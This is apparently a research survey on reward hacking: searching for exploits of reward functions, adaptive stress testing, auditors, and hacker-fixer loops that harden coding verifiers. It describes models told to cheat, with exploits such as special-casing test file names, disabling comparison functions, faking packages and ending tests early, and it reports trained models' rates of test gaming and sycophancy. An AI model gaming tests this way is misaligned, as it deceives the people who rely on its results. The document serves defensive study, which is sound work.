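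With a pass/fail verifier, an exploit can't score higher than a correct solution, so *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* compares behaviour instead. An attacking model wrote patches for 49 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The audit counted a patch as an exploit if it passed the tests but gave different results from the reference fix on a few probe inputs. For example, one patch set the required SSL variables only for the exact file names in the test. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 11 of the 49 tasks. The stronger Sonnet 5.5 found them for 28 or 29 in each of three runs, so the count depends heavily on the attacker.

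Comparing behaviour was necessary because, when the prompt for Sonnet 5.5 left out the reference fix, 28 of the 91 passing patches were that same fix. The model was told to cheat but in these cases solved the problem instead, presumably because the correct patch was often the shortest one that would pass.

**Disagreement between two rewards.** If two people write rewards for the same task, a falsifier can look for a trajectory that one reward scores highly and the other does not. Suppose a colleague's version gives the robot 1 each time it gets further than before, plus 10 at the goal. Both rewards give the straight walk 20. They differ by 49 on the robot that shuffles forever and by 45 on the one that shuffles before walking to the goal. The search doesn't show which reward is wrong, and it finds nothing if both people made the same mistake. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating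 Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement during training, both among the agent's value estimates and among annotators. It explicitly assumes that this disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be. That seems doubtful for hand-written rewards, which can be consistently wrong.

**Changes that should not matter.** Adding a step back and a step forward to the robot's walk leaves it where it was, so it shouldn't increase the return, but it adds 1. In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how a change in inputs should affect outputs. *Testing CPS with Design Assumptions-Based Metamorphic Relations and Genetic Programming* (2024) searches for violations of such rules in cyber-physical systems. Genetic search succeeded where random generation failed. Evaluator stress tests, which Shihab and colleagues proposed in a later version of their work, apply much the same idea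 to programs that score outputs. The tester changes something irrelevant to quality, such as formatting, and checks whether the score changes. Of the weaker targets, this is probably the most useful for the effort when rewards are hand-written, because "going in circles shouldn't earn reward" is much easier to write than a definition of good driving. But it only catches exploits that break a rule someone has thought of.

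The falsifier can also maximize the return and show the result to a person to judge. For the robot, it would produce the trajectory that earns 65, and anyone who watched 90 steps of shuffling would see the problem. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces ReQueST, a method that uses this idea to test reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict a person's ratings. An optimizer constructs imaginary trajectories, including some with the highest predicted reward and some on which several copies of the reward model disagree most. A user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model trains on the labels.

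On a simple navigation task, methods that gathered trajectories only by acting in the training environment learned to reward continuing past the goal. ReQueST's reward model rarely made such mistakes, and the researchers could correct them before deploying an agent. However, the "users" were programs that looked up the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how reliably people would spot an exploit. A person also has to judge each trajectory on its merits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that some of the high-reward responses its attacking model finds are not exploits.

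### What the falsifier should vary

The robot's 100 moves allow 3¹⁰⁰ sequences, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. A search over action sequences can represent every exploit, including the one that earns 65. But a fixed sequence can't react to what happens during a run. If the simulator involves chance and the falsifier fixes the random seed to make runs repeatable, the search may find a sequence that just happens to suit that seed. The trajectory replays perfectly with that seed, but no policy could learn to do it reliably. Rerunning a counterexample with fresh seeds takes little compute and can filter out these cases.

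The alternative is to search over the parameters of a policy, which chooses each move based on the current state. This can make the search much smaller, and a rule as simple as "at 0 go forward, at 1 go back" already earns 50. But searching this way also limits what can be found. A fixed rule that depends only on the position makes the same move every time it is at 0, so it can shuffle back and forth forever or walk to the goal, but it can't do one and then the other. The policy can produce the trajectory that earns 65 only if it has some memory or takes the step count as an input. If the policy being trained will have memory and the one in the search doesn't, the search may miss exploits that training can reach.

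Start states matter when episodes can begin in different places. In Reddy and colleagues' navigation task, the agent starts in one corner during training and in the opposite corner at test time. There is a trap in that opposite corner, and the agent rarely comes near it during training. Their method, ReQueST, could still query the user about the trap because it optimized the states as well as the actions, even where the resulting trajectory was physically impossible. Realistic trajectories worked better in a car-racing task, where the user would have struggled to interpret impossible ones. A search over start states also needs a threshold that changes with the start state. An honest robot earns only 11 from position 9, so if c stayed fixed at 20.5, a robot starting there could waste several pairs of steps without the falsifier detecting it.

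### Hackable pairs of rewards

The requirement "R ≥ c implies T" judges one trajectory at a time. The best-known formal definition of reward hacking compares policies instead. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average return of a policy π under two reward functions. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

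J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If J₁ is the proxy and J₂ the true reward, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the true reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, the straight walk gets a proxy return of 20 and a true return of 1, while the endless shuffle gets 50 and 0, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The robot that earns a proxy return of 65 also gets a true return of 1, so comparing it with the straight walk doesn't show that the pair is hackable. The true reward must include the deadline, just as the formula had to.

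The two definitions can disagree in both directions. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each. If the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, the pair of rewards is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan, because no plan has a higher proxy return and a lower true return than another. However, a robot that cleans only the attic and the bedroom earns the maximum proxy return of 2, which is a counterexample to "a return of 2 implies a clean house". Unhackability allows this because cleaning all three rooms also earns a proxy return of 2, and that tie is enough for training to settle on leaving the kitchen dirty.

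Now suppose the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 3 for the kitchen, while the proxy gives 1 for each room. Cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen under the proxy (2 against 1) but lower under the true reward (2.5 against 3), so this pair of reward functions is hackable. Yet the robot can get a proxy return of 3 only by cleaning every room, so "a return of 3 implies a clean house" has no counterexample, and a robot that maximizes the proxy cleans the whole house. The difference in ranking matters only if training stops early or the robot has time for only some of the rooms.

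Once policies can act at random, nearly every pair of rewards is hackable. In the earlier example where the proxy ignores the kitchen, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing averages 1.2 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen gets 1 from the proxy and 2 from the true reward. The proxy ranks the first robot higher and the true reward ranks the second higher, so the pair is now hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies that may randomize, two rewards are hackable unless they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't avoid this.

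There is a proof that, for finite sets of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without reproducing the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof needs one more condition, which excludes some degenerate sets of policies.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable pair is far from certain to lead to hacking. One reason is that the definition is symmetric, so it also counts behaviour with low proxy reward and high true reward. Such behaviour is unlikely to arise by accident, just as an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, the best one under the proxy and a trusted reference. A positive result then means that perfect training on the proxy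 would produce a worse policy than the reference the designer already has. But computing the best policy under the proxy means doing the training that the search was supposed to precede.

Averages have the clear advantage of discounting luck. A model that guesses on a four-option question passes a quarter of the time without doing the work, and each lucky pass is a counterexample to the requirement on single trajectories. Whether guessing earns more reward than honest attempts depends on how often honest attempts succeed, which only the averages include.

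Singha instead defines reward hacking at a single step, as a state and action for which the proxy reward is far above the true one. This definition leaves out exploits that consist of repeating a step, as with the robot on the line. No single forward step earns the robot more than 1, and the first one is legitimate.

### Hard cases

Neither definition detects exploits of simulator bugs. Skalse and colleagues mention a simulated runner called Half-Cheetah that learned to cartwheel and outperformed earlier agents by so much that it broke the simulator. A task formula about forward speed would take the speed from the same simulator, so it would be satisfied however absurd the motion was. A true reward computed from the simulated state has the same problem. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers this case by comparing two transition functions instead of two rewards. The simulator is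 exploitable if one policy ranks above another in simulation but below it in reality. Checking this requires real-world tests or a better simulator. A simpler partial fix is to add physical limits to the task formula, such as a top speed, so that impossible motion counts as failing the task.

An acceptable solution that the designer didn't expect can be mistaken for an exploit if the specification describes a method instead of a result. For example, "behaves like the reference" may rule out a route that "reaches the goal within 20 steps" would allow. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* gives some idea of how often this happens. It examined 873 patches that had passed their tests and been included in a coding model's training data. Of these, 169 behaved differently from the reference on an input that the task description covers. One language model judged 60 of the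 169 to be wrong, 91 harmless and 18 unclear. A second model judged 88 to be wrong, and no person labelled any of them. Even so, many of the patches this check flags are probably acceptable. Skalse and colleagues' definition avoids the problem in principle, because the true reward would score a good solution highly. In practice, someone has to write that reward and may not have anticipated the solution.

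An agent can reach a correct result by illegitimate means. *The Verification Horizon*, for example, counts retrieving the real patch from the internet as reward hacking. That patch passes the tests and matches the reference on every input, so any check of the final program will approve it. The task formula therefore has to cover the whole trajectory, for instance by requiring that the agent never open the page where the fix was published. Temporal logic is well suited to such requirements, but the designer has to think of them.

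In the last case, the task formula itself is wrong. If it is too strict, the falsifier will tend to return good solutions as counterexamples, because it searches for trajectories that earn high reward but fail the formula. This mistake at least becomes visible when someone reads the counterexamples. In 15 of the harmless cases above, the patch followed the task description more closely than the reference did, so the comparison had exposed a fault in the reference.

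If a task formula is too lenient, the search can miss exploits. One cause is vacuous satisfaction, where a condition holds only because the situation it covers never arises. "Whenever the battery is low, return to the charger" is true of every episode in which the battery stays full. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) found that policies with the same return and success at satisfying their specification could differ in how much of the specification ever applied. A designer can test a task formula before relying on it, using a few trajectories that clearly do the task and a few that clearly don't.

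A better verifier doesn't fix a badly specified task. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* studies models whose reward comes from a written list of criteria, and it distinguishes two problems. In the first, the verifier gives credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet. In the second, the list leads even strong verifiers to prefer worse answers. Stronger verifiers greatly reduced the first problem, but the second is a fault in the list, so fixing it would require rewriting the list.

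### Has anyone done this?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a robustness-guided falsifier for reward functions. The closest work either tests learned reward models, as ReQueST does, or has language models attack the tests in coding environments. Neither approach computes a robustness score from a task formula.

*Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a formal check of reward code. In one of its tasks, an agent has to open a room, pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. A language model writes a logical formula that defines when each subtask is complete. The agent gets a reward when the formula becomes true and a penalty when it becomes false again, which discourages shuffling like that of the robot on the line.

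An SMT solver, which decides whether a set of logical constraints can all hold at once, then tests these formulas against a symbolic model of the environment. It looks for a trajectory of fixed length that breaks a specification. If it finds one, the language model receives the counterexample in its prompt and revises the formula.

The main specification is that if the task is complete at the end, each subtask's formula must have been true at some point. This is the converse of what a search for exploits needs, because it catches a reward function that fails to reward a completed task, whereas an exploit earns reward without completing the task. Other specifications partly check for exploits by requiring that the agent be near the object just before the subtask counts as complete, and that the formula never become true in some trajectories, which rules out a formula that is always satisfied.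 None of them requires the task to be finished whenever the return is high, although the same solver could presumably check that too.

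## Learning agents as the search engine, and the repair of what they find

S-TaLiRo and Breach search over short lists of numbers, such as the ten throttle and brake settings of the simulated car. Many reward exploits don't fit in such a list. The robot on the line earns 65 by changing direction at almost every one of its 100 steps, which seven or ten control points can't describe. When the agent writes code, it isn't clear what the numbers would be. A patch that cheats unit tests is text, and changing it at random nearly always gives a program that doesn't run.

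A learner can search in both cases because it chooses each action after seeing the results of the previous ones and learns from earlier episodes. As Corso and colleagues describe it, an optimizer looks for one sequence of disturbances, while a reinforcement learning agent looks for a policy that picks a disturbance for each state. For code, the learner is usually a language model that can already program and is told to cheat.

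### Learned falsifiers in engineering

A tool like S-TaLiRo gets one score for a whole episode, so it can't tell that the first half was promising and the second half spoiled it. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore turned the search into a game that an adversary plays one step at a time. The adversary picks a disturbance at each step, such as a gust of wind, and collects these rewards:

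| When | The adversary's reward |
|---|---|
| At each step before the end | log *p*, where *p* is the probability of the disturbance it picked |
| The episode ends in a failure | A fixed bonus |
| The episode ends without a failure | −*d*, where *d* is how far the system was from failing |

If the bonus is large enough, the adversary first learns to cause a failure and then looks for the most probable one. Suppose that either two gusts, each with a probability of 0.1, or a single swerve with a probability of 0.0001 would cause a collision. The adversary's penalty is 4.6 for the gusts and 9.2 for the swerve, so it learns to choose the gusts. Lee and colleagues included the probabilities because a failure is almost always possible if anything may happen. For example, an oncoming car can swerve into the test car's lane at the last moment, but an engineer learns very little from this.

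They applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, and reported the most likely near-collisions to its developers. The prototypes were compiled software whose internal state was hidden, so the adversary controlled only the simulator's random seeds and returned to an earlier situation by replaying them. A second version runs two systems side by side and rewards the adversary when one fails and the other doesn't. A designer could use the same setup to look for disagreement between two reward functions.

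Lee and colleagues' adversary used Monte Carlo tree search. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) found that deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network chooses the disturbances, reached more probable failures than tree search did, with less computation. Both kinds of learner can keep repeating what they already know instead of exploring. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, observed that adaptive stress testing tends to keep finding the same types of failure, and they had to add knowledge about driving to get more variety.

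In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Akazaki, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained agents to break STL requirements on the automatic transmission model. At each step the agent received a reward of exp(−ρ) − 1, where ρ is the current robustness. Satisfying the requirement by a margin of 5 gives about −0.99 and violating it by 2 gives about 6.4, so one violation outweighs several safe steps. The total reward therefore depends roughly on the minimum robustness over time, which is how STL defines the robustness of an "always" requirement.

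Each method had 20 runs of up to 200 simulations per requirement. On a simple speed limit, one learning algorithm succeeded in all 20 runs and another in 13, while simulated annealing and the cross-entropy method (which, like CMA-ES, keeps sampling near its best inputs) never succeeded. On two requirements about gears, the cross-entropy method did best, with 17 successful runs, compared with 15 for the better learner and only one or two for the other. For one of these requirements, the researchers attributed this result to all its variables being discrete, which suggests that learners also do poorly where the score is flat.

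*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) studied a simulated humanoid trained to stand, which fell about once in 110,000 episodes. The score was flat almost everywhere because nothing measured how close the humanoid came to falling in the other episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the training took.

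They solved this by using the falls from earlier in training, when the agent was weaker and fell much more often. They trained a neural network to predict the chance of a fall from the starting posture and the stage of training. To test the finished agent, they drew many starting postures at random, simulated only the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. In the median case, this took 3,100 times fewer episodes than random testing. For a simulated racing car that sometimes hit walls, the factor was 198.

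The method assumes that weak agents fail in ways related to the failures of strong ones, though not necessarily in exactly the same situations. When the researchers replayed the starting postures that had led to falls in training, one humanoid agent no longer fell from any of them. The network still helped because it had learned what difficult postures have in common. Before training there are no earlier versions of the agent to learn from, but a designer may have a smaller or older model to use instead.

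### A hacker that has to avoid an auditor

When the reward comes from a reward model, there is usually no task formula to tell exploits from good answers. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, from February 2026, trains a classifier to do this while the search is running. One language model, the hacker, learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model. A small network, the auditor, learns to recognise the hacker's exploits. The hacker maximizes the average of

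R(x, y) + λ log A(x, y)

minus β D(H, π₀), where x is a prompt and y is the hacker's response.

R is the proxy reward, which pushes the hacker toward anything that scores well. A is the auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. The logarithm of A is never positive, so this term penalizes responses that look like exploits. The researchers set λ to 0.5, so a response rated 0.9 by the auditor loses about 0.05, and one rated 0.01 loses 2.3.

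D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the hacker H has moved from π₀, the model it started as. With β at 0.1, this term keeps the hacker writing plausible language instead of gibberish that happens to score well. The divergence includes the average of log π₀(y), the log-probability of the same response under the starting model. This part works much like log *p* in adaptive stress testing, because both favour failures that are likely to occur anyway.

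To train the auditor, the researchers needed examples of exploits, but not every high-scoring response from the hacker was one. They therefore compared the hacker's answers with pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred answer 2, the rejected answer 1 and the hacker's answer 4. The hacker's answer beats the preferred one by twice the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, so its excess G is 2. The researchers then compared two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected answer to the preferred one and from the rejected answer to the hacker's. If the similarity C of these directions is 0.9, the hacker's answer has probably improved in the way people wanted, but if C is 0.1, it has probably gained its score in some other way. The suspicion score is (1 − C) × G, which is 0.2 in the first case and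 1.8 in the second.

When the hacker's objective multiplied R by a power of A instead of adding the logarithm, the yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44. An honest, excellent answer scores highly on both factors, so the hacker drifted toward writing good answers. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 sometimes solved coding problems when it was told to cheat on them.

After the search, the researchers trained an ordinary policy and reduced its reward whenever the auditor suspected an exploit. On Llama-3.1-8B, normal training raised the rate of sycophancy (giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees) from 34.1% to 67.6%, while training with the auditor left it at 36.4%. The rate of gaming unit tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% without the auditor and to 18.4% with it, and the model also solved slightly more problems honestly. Retraining the reward model once on the hacker's exploits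 helped less, leaving sycophancy at 43.1% and test gaming at 32.3%.

The hacker's learning carried over between tasks more than the auditor's did. A hacker trained only to game unit tests also became more sycophantic, with its rate rising from 36.2% to 58.7%. An auditor trained on sycophancy could spot overlong answers quite well, and vice versa, but neither auditor was much better than chance at spotting code gaming. The method also needs access to the reward model's activations. A verifier that runs unit tests has no activations, so most of the reward code in coding environments would need a different approach.

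### Attack, repair and attack again

One advantage of a verifier made of ordinary code is that someone can repair it directly. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) automated such repairs in June, and *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, by many of the same researchers, extended that work in October.

Both papers start from an audit in which models tried to cheat on command-line tasks. The October paper counts 409 exploitable tasks out of 1,860 and the June paper 323 out of 1,968, but these counts almost certainly come from the same attacks, so they aren't independent evidence. Both papers report 4,848 attempts that passed the verifier, of which a judging model classed 3,632 as exploits and the rest as honest solutions. Both also count 238 exploitable tasks in SETA, one of the benchmarks. The counts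 differ only in the Terminal Bench family, whose parts overlap.

The audit also showed that one task often has several unrelated exploits, so blocking one can leave the others open. For a task about setting up a virtual display, the models found three, which involved fake software packages, a fake process and a fake program.

The October version of the loop works like this:

1. **Separation.** The software runs a reference solution, notes which files it changes, and makes a list of files to copy. The verifier then runs in a fresh container that receives only those files, so the agent can't edit the verifier itself.
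2. **Attack.** A language model, the hacker, reads the task and the verifier's code. It has up to three attempts to earn full reward without doing the task.
3. **Judgment.** Another model decides whether a passing attempt was an exploit or an honest solution.
4. **Repair.** If it was an exploit, a fixer model edits the verifier, the environment or the list of files.
5. **Checks.** The repair has to pass a review and let honest solutions through. If it doesn't, the fixer gets the reasons and tries again.
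6. **Renewed search.** The hacker attacks the repaired verifier. The loop ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if the hacker runs out of successful attacks.

This is falsification where the threshold *c* is a pass and the judge replaces the task formula *T*. The hacker has no robustness score to guide it, but after a failed attempt it gets a summary and the verifier's output.

The researchers ran the loop on GPT-5.6-Luna, a relatively weak model, and then had stronger models attack the results. The table covers Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal Bench tasks, with three attempts per task in each condition. "Code in view" means Opus 5 could read the verifier's code.

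| State of the verifier | Honest attempts that passed | Attacks that succeeded, code hidden | Attacks that succeeded, code in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separated only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| One repair, with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| One repair, no checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 72.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, no checks | 71.2% | 7.5% | 57.5% |
| Up to 15 rounds, with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

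Separation stops many attacks by a model that can't see the code, but it hardly affects one that can. The repairs account for nearly all of the fall from 99.3% to 63.1%. Even so, Opus 5 could exploit 71.6% of the tasks at least once in three attempts.

For the single repair, the researchers collected up to 15 successful attacks on the separated verifier and had the fixer address them all at once. With the same checks in place, this left Opus 5 with a success rate of 83.3%, 20 points worse than the loop, which had already reached 76.8% after two rounds. The loop cost about six times as much per task, and the researchers acknowledge that the extra spending could explain part of the gap.

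However, some exploits appear only after a repair. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Astropy, an astronomy library. Early in the loop, the fixer added tests that the agent couldn't replace. The hacker then disabled a comparison function that the new tests relied on, and later interfered with the fixer's substitute for it. Further attacks made up answers for the known test cases or ended the tests early. The single repair had added similar tests but left the comparison function exposed, because none of the attacks on the original tests had needed to tamper with it. When Opus 5 could see the code, it beat the singly repaired verifier in all three attempts and the loop's verifier in none.

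Later rounds helped less. When Opus 5 could see the code, its success rate fell by 19 points in the first two rounds and by 14 in the next thirteen. It was still falling at the end, so more rounds would probably have helped a little.

The tasks that Zhong and colleagues used from KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics processors, all have the same verifier code, so fixers could also copy repairs from one task to another. All the defences added to the first task's final verifier came from fixers working on 13 other tasks.

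### Keeping honest solutions valid

A verifier that rejects everything can't be exploited, so a low success rate for attacks means little without the success rate for honest attempts. Zhong and colleagues ran into this problem on KernelBench. To save time, they checked each repair only against the reference solution, which didn't use a standard function that most honest solutions rely on. The final verifier blocked every attack in their test set, but it also rejected every honest program written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers then showed the fixer one honest program that had failed, and it relaxed two of the checks. After that, 98% of Gemini's honest programs and 92% of Opus's passed, and the attacks still failed.

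The October loop checks every repair in three ways. A reviewing model rejects repairs that weaken real tests or change what the task requires. The software then replays known honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a model without access to the verifier or the reference solution attempts the task from scratch.

The fresh attempt catches mistakes that replaying can miss. In a task about building an image classifier, all 11 stored solutions passed after one repair, but a new solution failed because it kept part of its program in a file that the repair had dropped from the list of files to copy. The fixer put the file back on the list and kept its other changes.

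These checks explain why verifiers repaired without them look more secure in the table. Those verifiers block more attacks partly because they reject more attempts of every kind, including more than a quarter of Opus 5's honest attempts after 15 rounds. Even with the full set of checks, the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that passed on SETA fell from 92.5% to 84.5%. In training, each wrong rejection withholds reward from a model that did the work, so a designer might reasonably accept a few remaining exploits to avoid wrong rejections.

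### Can a weak model stand in for a stronger one?

Both papers present their results as evidence that weak models can prepare environments for stronger ones. Zhong and colleagues' loop, run on Gemini 3 Flash, reduced the success rate of the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro on 77 Terminal Bench tasks from 39% to 17%. In the October experiments, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks across three benchmarks before the repairs, without seeing the verifier's code. After the repairs, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them.

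The weak model managed this largely because it could read the verifier's code. When the researchers hid the code from the hacker in the loop, Opus 5, which could still read it, had a final success rate of 91.2% instead of 63.1%. Zhong and colleagues describe a KernelBench exploit that slows down the reference program instead of speeding up the model's own. Hackers that could read the code found this exploit twice, while 49 attempts without the code failed to find it. A designer searching before training always has the reward code, so this advantage is always available.

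These results measure repairs, so they are weaker evidence about whether a weak model finds the same exploits as a strong one. A good repair can block exploits that nobody has found, as separation does. Where researchers have counted exploits, the weaker model found far fewer, as with Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5.5 on the SWE-bench tasks. The October researchers also chose their 102 tasks from those that Luna could both solve and exploit, so their experiment can't show how often Opus 5 would find an exploit in a task where Luna had found none, which is what a designer most needs to know after a search finds no exploits.

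Uesato and colleagues' assumption that weak and strong agents fail in related ways also matters here. Zhong and colleagues argue similarly that language models of the same generation learn from similar data and so tend to find the same exploits. Their results fit this argument: the repairs cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks by more than half, but when it followed exploits that people had invented, its success rate fell only from 50% to 39%. The argument is weaker for a policy that may discover an exploit during training that no current model would try.

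The choice of attacker also affects how good the repairs look. On KernelBench, the October loop reduced Opus 5's success rate to zero when the verifier's code was hidden, but the rate was still 81.1% when Opus 5 could read the code. The exploits were still there, but Opus 5 couldn't find them without reading the verifier. A policy in training falls between these two conditions. It usually can't read the verifier, but it gets a score for every attempt and may make thousands of them.

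At least one developer has used this kind of search to prepare for training. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a language model report, describes a "hack agent" that probed the reinforcement learning environments after an initial clean-up. It found many exploits that the developers had not seen in training and that their clean-up had missed. They tightened the environments and reran the agent until it found no more. Zarov and colleagues' policy also found exploits that code review had missed. An agent that attacks an environment is probably a much better auditor than one that only reads the code.

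### Does the search cost as much as the training?

Reinforcement learning is itself a search for high proxy reward. If the falsifier is a reinforcement learning agent the same size as the policy, maximizing the same score in the same simulator, running it amounts to training the policy. The designer might as well start the real run and watch for exploits. A learned falsifier is only worthwhile if it needs much less computation than the real run or finds exploits much sooner.

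Adversarial Reward Auditing doesn't clearly pass this test. Its hacker starts from the same model as the final policy and learns with the same algorithm. The paper reports about 72 hours on eight GPUs, but not how much of that time went to the hacker. The method also produces an auditor that can be used throughout later training, so it is better seen as part of training than as a quick check beforehand.

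The engineering methods look less computationally demanding, but search times and simulation counts can leave out much of the computation. For the humanoid, Uesato and colleagues needed 70 minutes to train the failure predictor and then about 6 minutes to find a fall, compared with an expected 77 hours of random testing. That excludes the computation needed to generate the training data, which they already had from training the agent. Akazaki and colleagues' learners needed few simulations, but each one involved a lot of computation. On three requirements, with the shortest time step, the learners had not finished after five days.

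Language models that follow instructions avoid most of this cost, because they are already trained and the same model can attack any number of tasks. The October loop cost an average of $1.45 per task on Terminal Bench, $1.65 on SETA and $4.42 on KernelBench. These figures cover repairs as well as attacks but omit some calls to the judging and reviewing models. At the SETA rate, 10,000 training tasks would cost about $16,500. Zhong and colleagues estimate that all their experiments, including the tests with stronger models, cost about $5,000 in model use.

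No one has published the compute used by both a search and a training run on the same tasks, but the number of attempts allows a rough comparison. The hacker makes at most 45 attempts per task, three in each of 15 rounds. A training run may well make as many attempts at each task, with a larger model and the added computation of updating its weights.

A model instructed to look for exploits also has a head start over training, because a search can stop at the first success, whereas a policy has to earn reward from an exploit many times before it becomes a habit. EleutherAI's experiments with Qwen models also suggest that the instruction alone can save a great deal of exploration.

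So the objection applies to learners that must be retrained for each reward, but much less to language models that only need a prompt. The work required may become a problem again as environments grow. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, argue that hardening gets more difficult as environments become more complex. Instead of hardening environments, they try to forecast when exploiting will take over. It is also unclear how much the repairs help in training. The October researchers tested their verifiers only against models told to cheat. They have not yet trained a model on the repaired tasks to see whether it exploits them less, and leave this to future work.

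## From an exploit that exists to one that training finds

A search that costs far less than training could foretell which exploits the policy will learn if four premises held:

1. The search and the training take place in the same environment.
2. The learner can reach any behaviour that the optimizer reached.
3. When a reward has several exploits, the optimizer and the learner settle on the same ones.
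4. The search is at least as strong as the training.

If the first three hold, a counterexample predicts what the policy will do. If the first and last hold and the search finds no counterexample, the policy won't find one either.

### Searching and training in the same environment

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used CMA-ES to search for a good reward function, then trained agents that could take an action missing from the search environment. The tasks were set in small grid worlds and involved, for example, picking up a key and unlocking a door. Agents often fail to learn such tasks from the task reward alone, so Metoyer added a second reward for four kinds of event: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, and opening or closing a door or box.

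Each kind of event has a need *h*, a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and falls when the event happens. The agent's drive is

V = w₁h₁² + w₂h₂² + w₃h₃² + w₄h₄²,

and the second reward at each step is the amount by which V falls. CMA-ES tried 120 settings of the weights and of the rates at which needs fall and refill. With the setting that Metoyer selected, all 20 agents solved the key-and-door task, against 8 of 20 with the task reward alone.

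The new action set every need to zero. The selected weights add up to about 2.56, so using the action at the first step gives an immediate reward of 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Metoyer used this calculation to predict, before training any agent with the reset available, that learning would collapse. Learning did collapse, with only 4 of 20 agents solving the task. The success rate averaged over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 that agents reached without any second reward.

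Metoyer used the search to choose a reward rather than to find exploits, but a falsifier has the same limitation. If it runs without internet access, it can't find an exploit in which the agent downloads the answer. This premise is still the easiest of the four to satisfy, because the designer can run the search in the training environment itself. They would have to repeat the search whenever the environment changes, since even a fix, like those that Zarov and colleagues made during training, can create a new exploit.

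Including the reset action in the search would not have been enough here, though. The second reward is given only for decreases in V, and V can't drop below zero, so an agent can get at most 0.64 from it over an episode, however often it resets. An agent that resets and also solves the task gets a higher return than one that only resets, so the best trajectory under this reward solves the task. A falsifier that searches for returns above those of an honest solution would therefore not count resetting alone as a counterexample.

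So the agents failed because they learned badly, even though solving the task would have earned more reward. Presumably the reset used up the rewards for picking up the key and opening the door, which had guided them before. In the last tenth of training they chose the reset on 7.9% of steps, less often than if they had picked at random among their seven actions, so they hadn't settled into resetting constantly either.

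### What a learner can reach

A reward determines which behaviour earns the most, but the learner may not learn that behaviour. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) examines this difference in a grid world of 25 squares. The agent starts in one corner and earns 10 for reaching the opposite one, eight steps away. Falling into either of two pits ends the episode and subtracts 10, and each ordinary step subtracts 0.1. In a world this small, a method called value iteration can compute the best policy exactly, which makes it a perfect search. Jueng changed the reward for falling into a pit and compared the exact best policy with what Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, learned from experience.

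The learner discounts later rewards, here by 5% for each step of delay. If P is the reward for a pit, and the nearest pit is four steps away, the two routes are worth

goal: 10 × 0.95⁷ − 0.60 = 6.38

pit: P × 0.95³ − 0.29

| Reward for the pit | Value of going to the goal | Value of going to the pit | Best policy | What Q-learning learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (original) | 6.38 | −8.86 | Goal | Goal |
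| +5 | 6.38 | 4.00 | Goal | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |
| +20 | 6.38 | 16.86 | Pit | Pit, in 10 of 10 runs |

At +20 the forecast works. The exact search finds the reward's exploit, and so does every learner.

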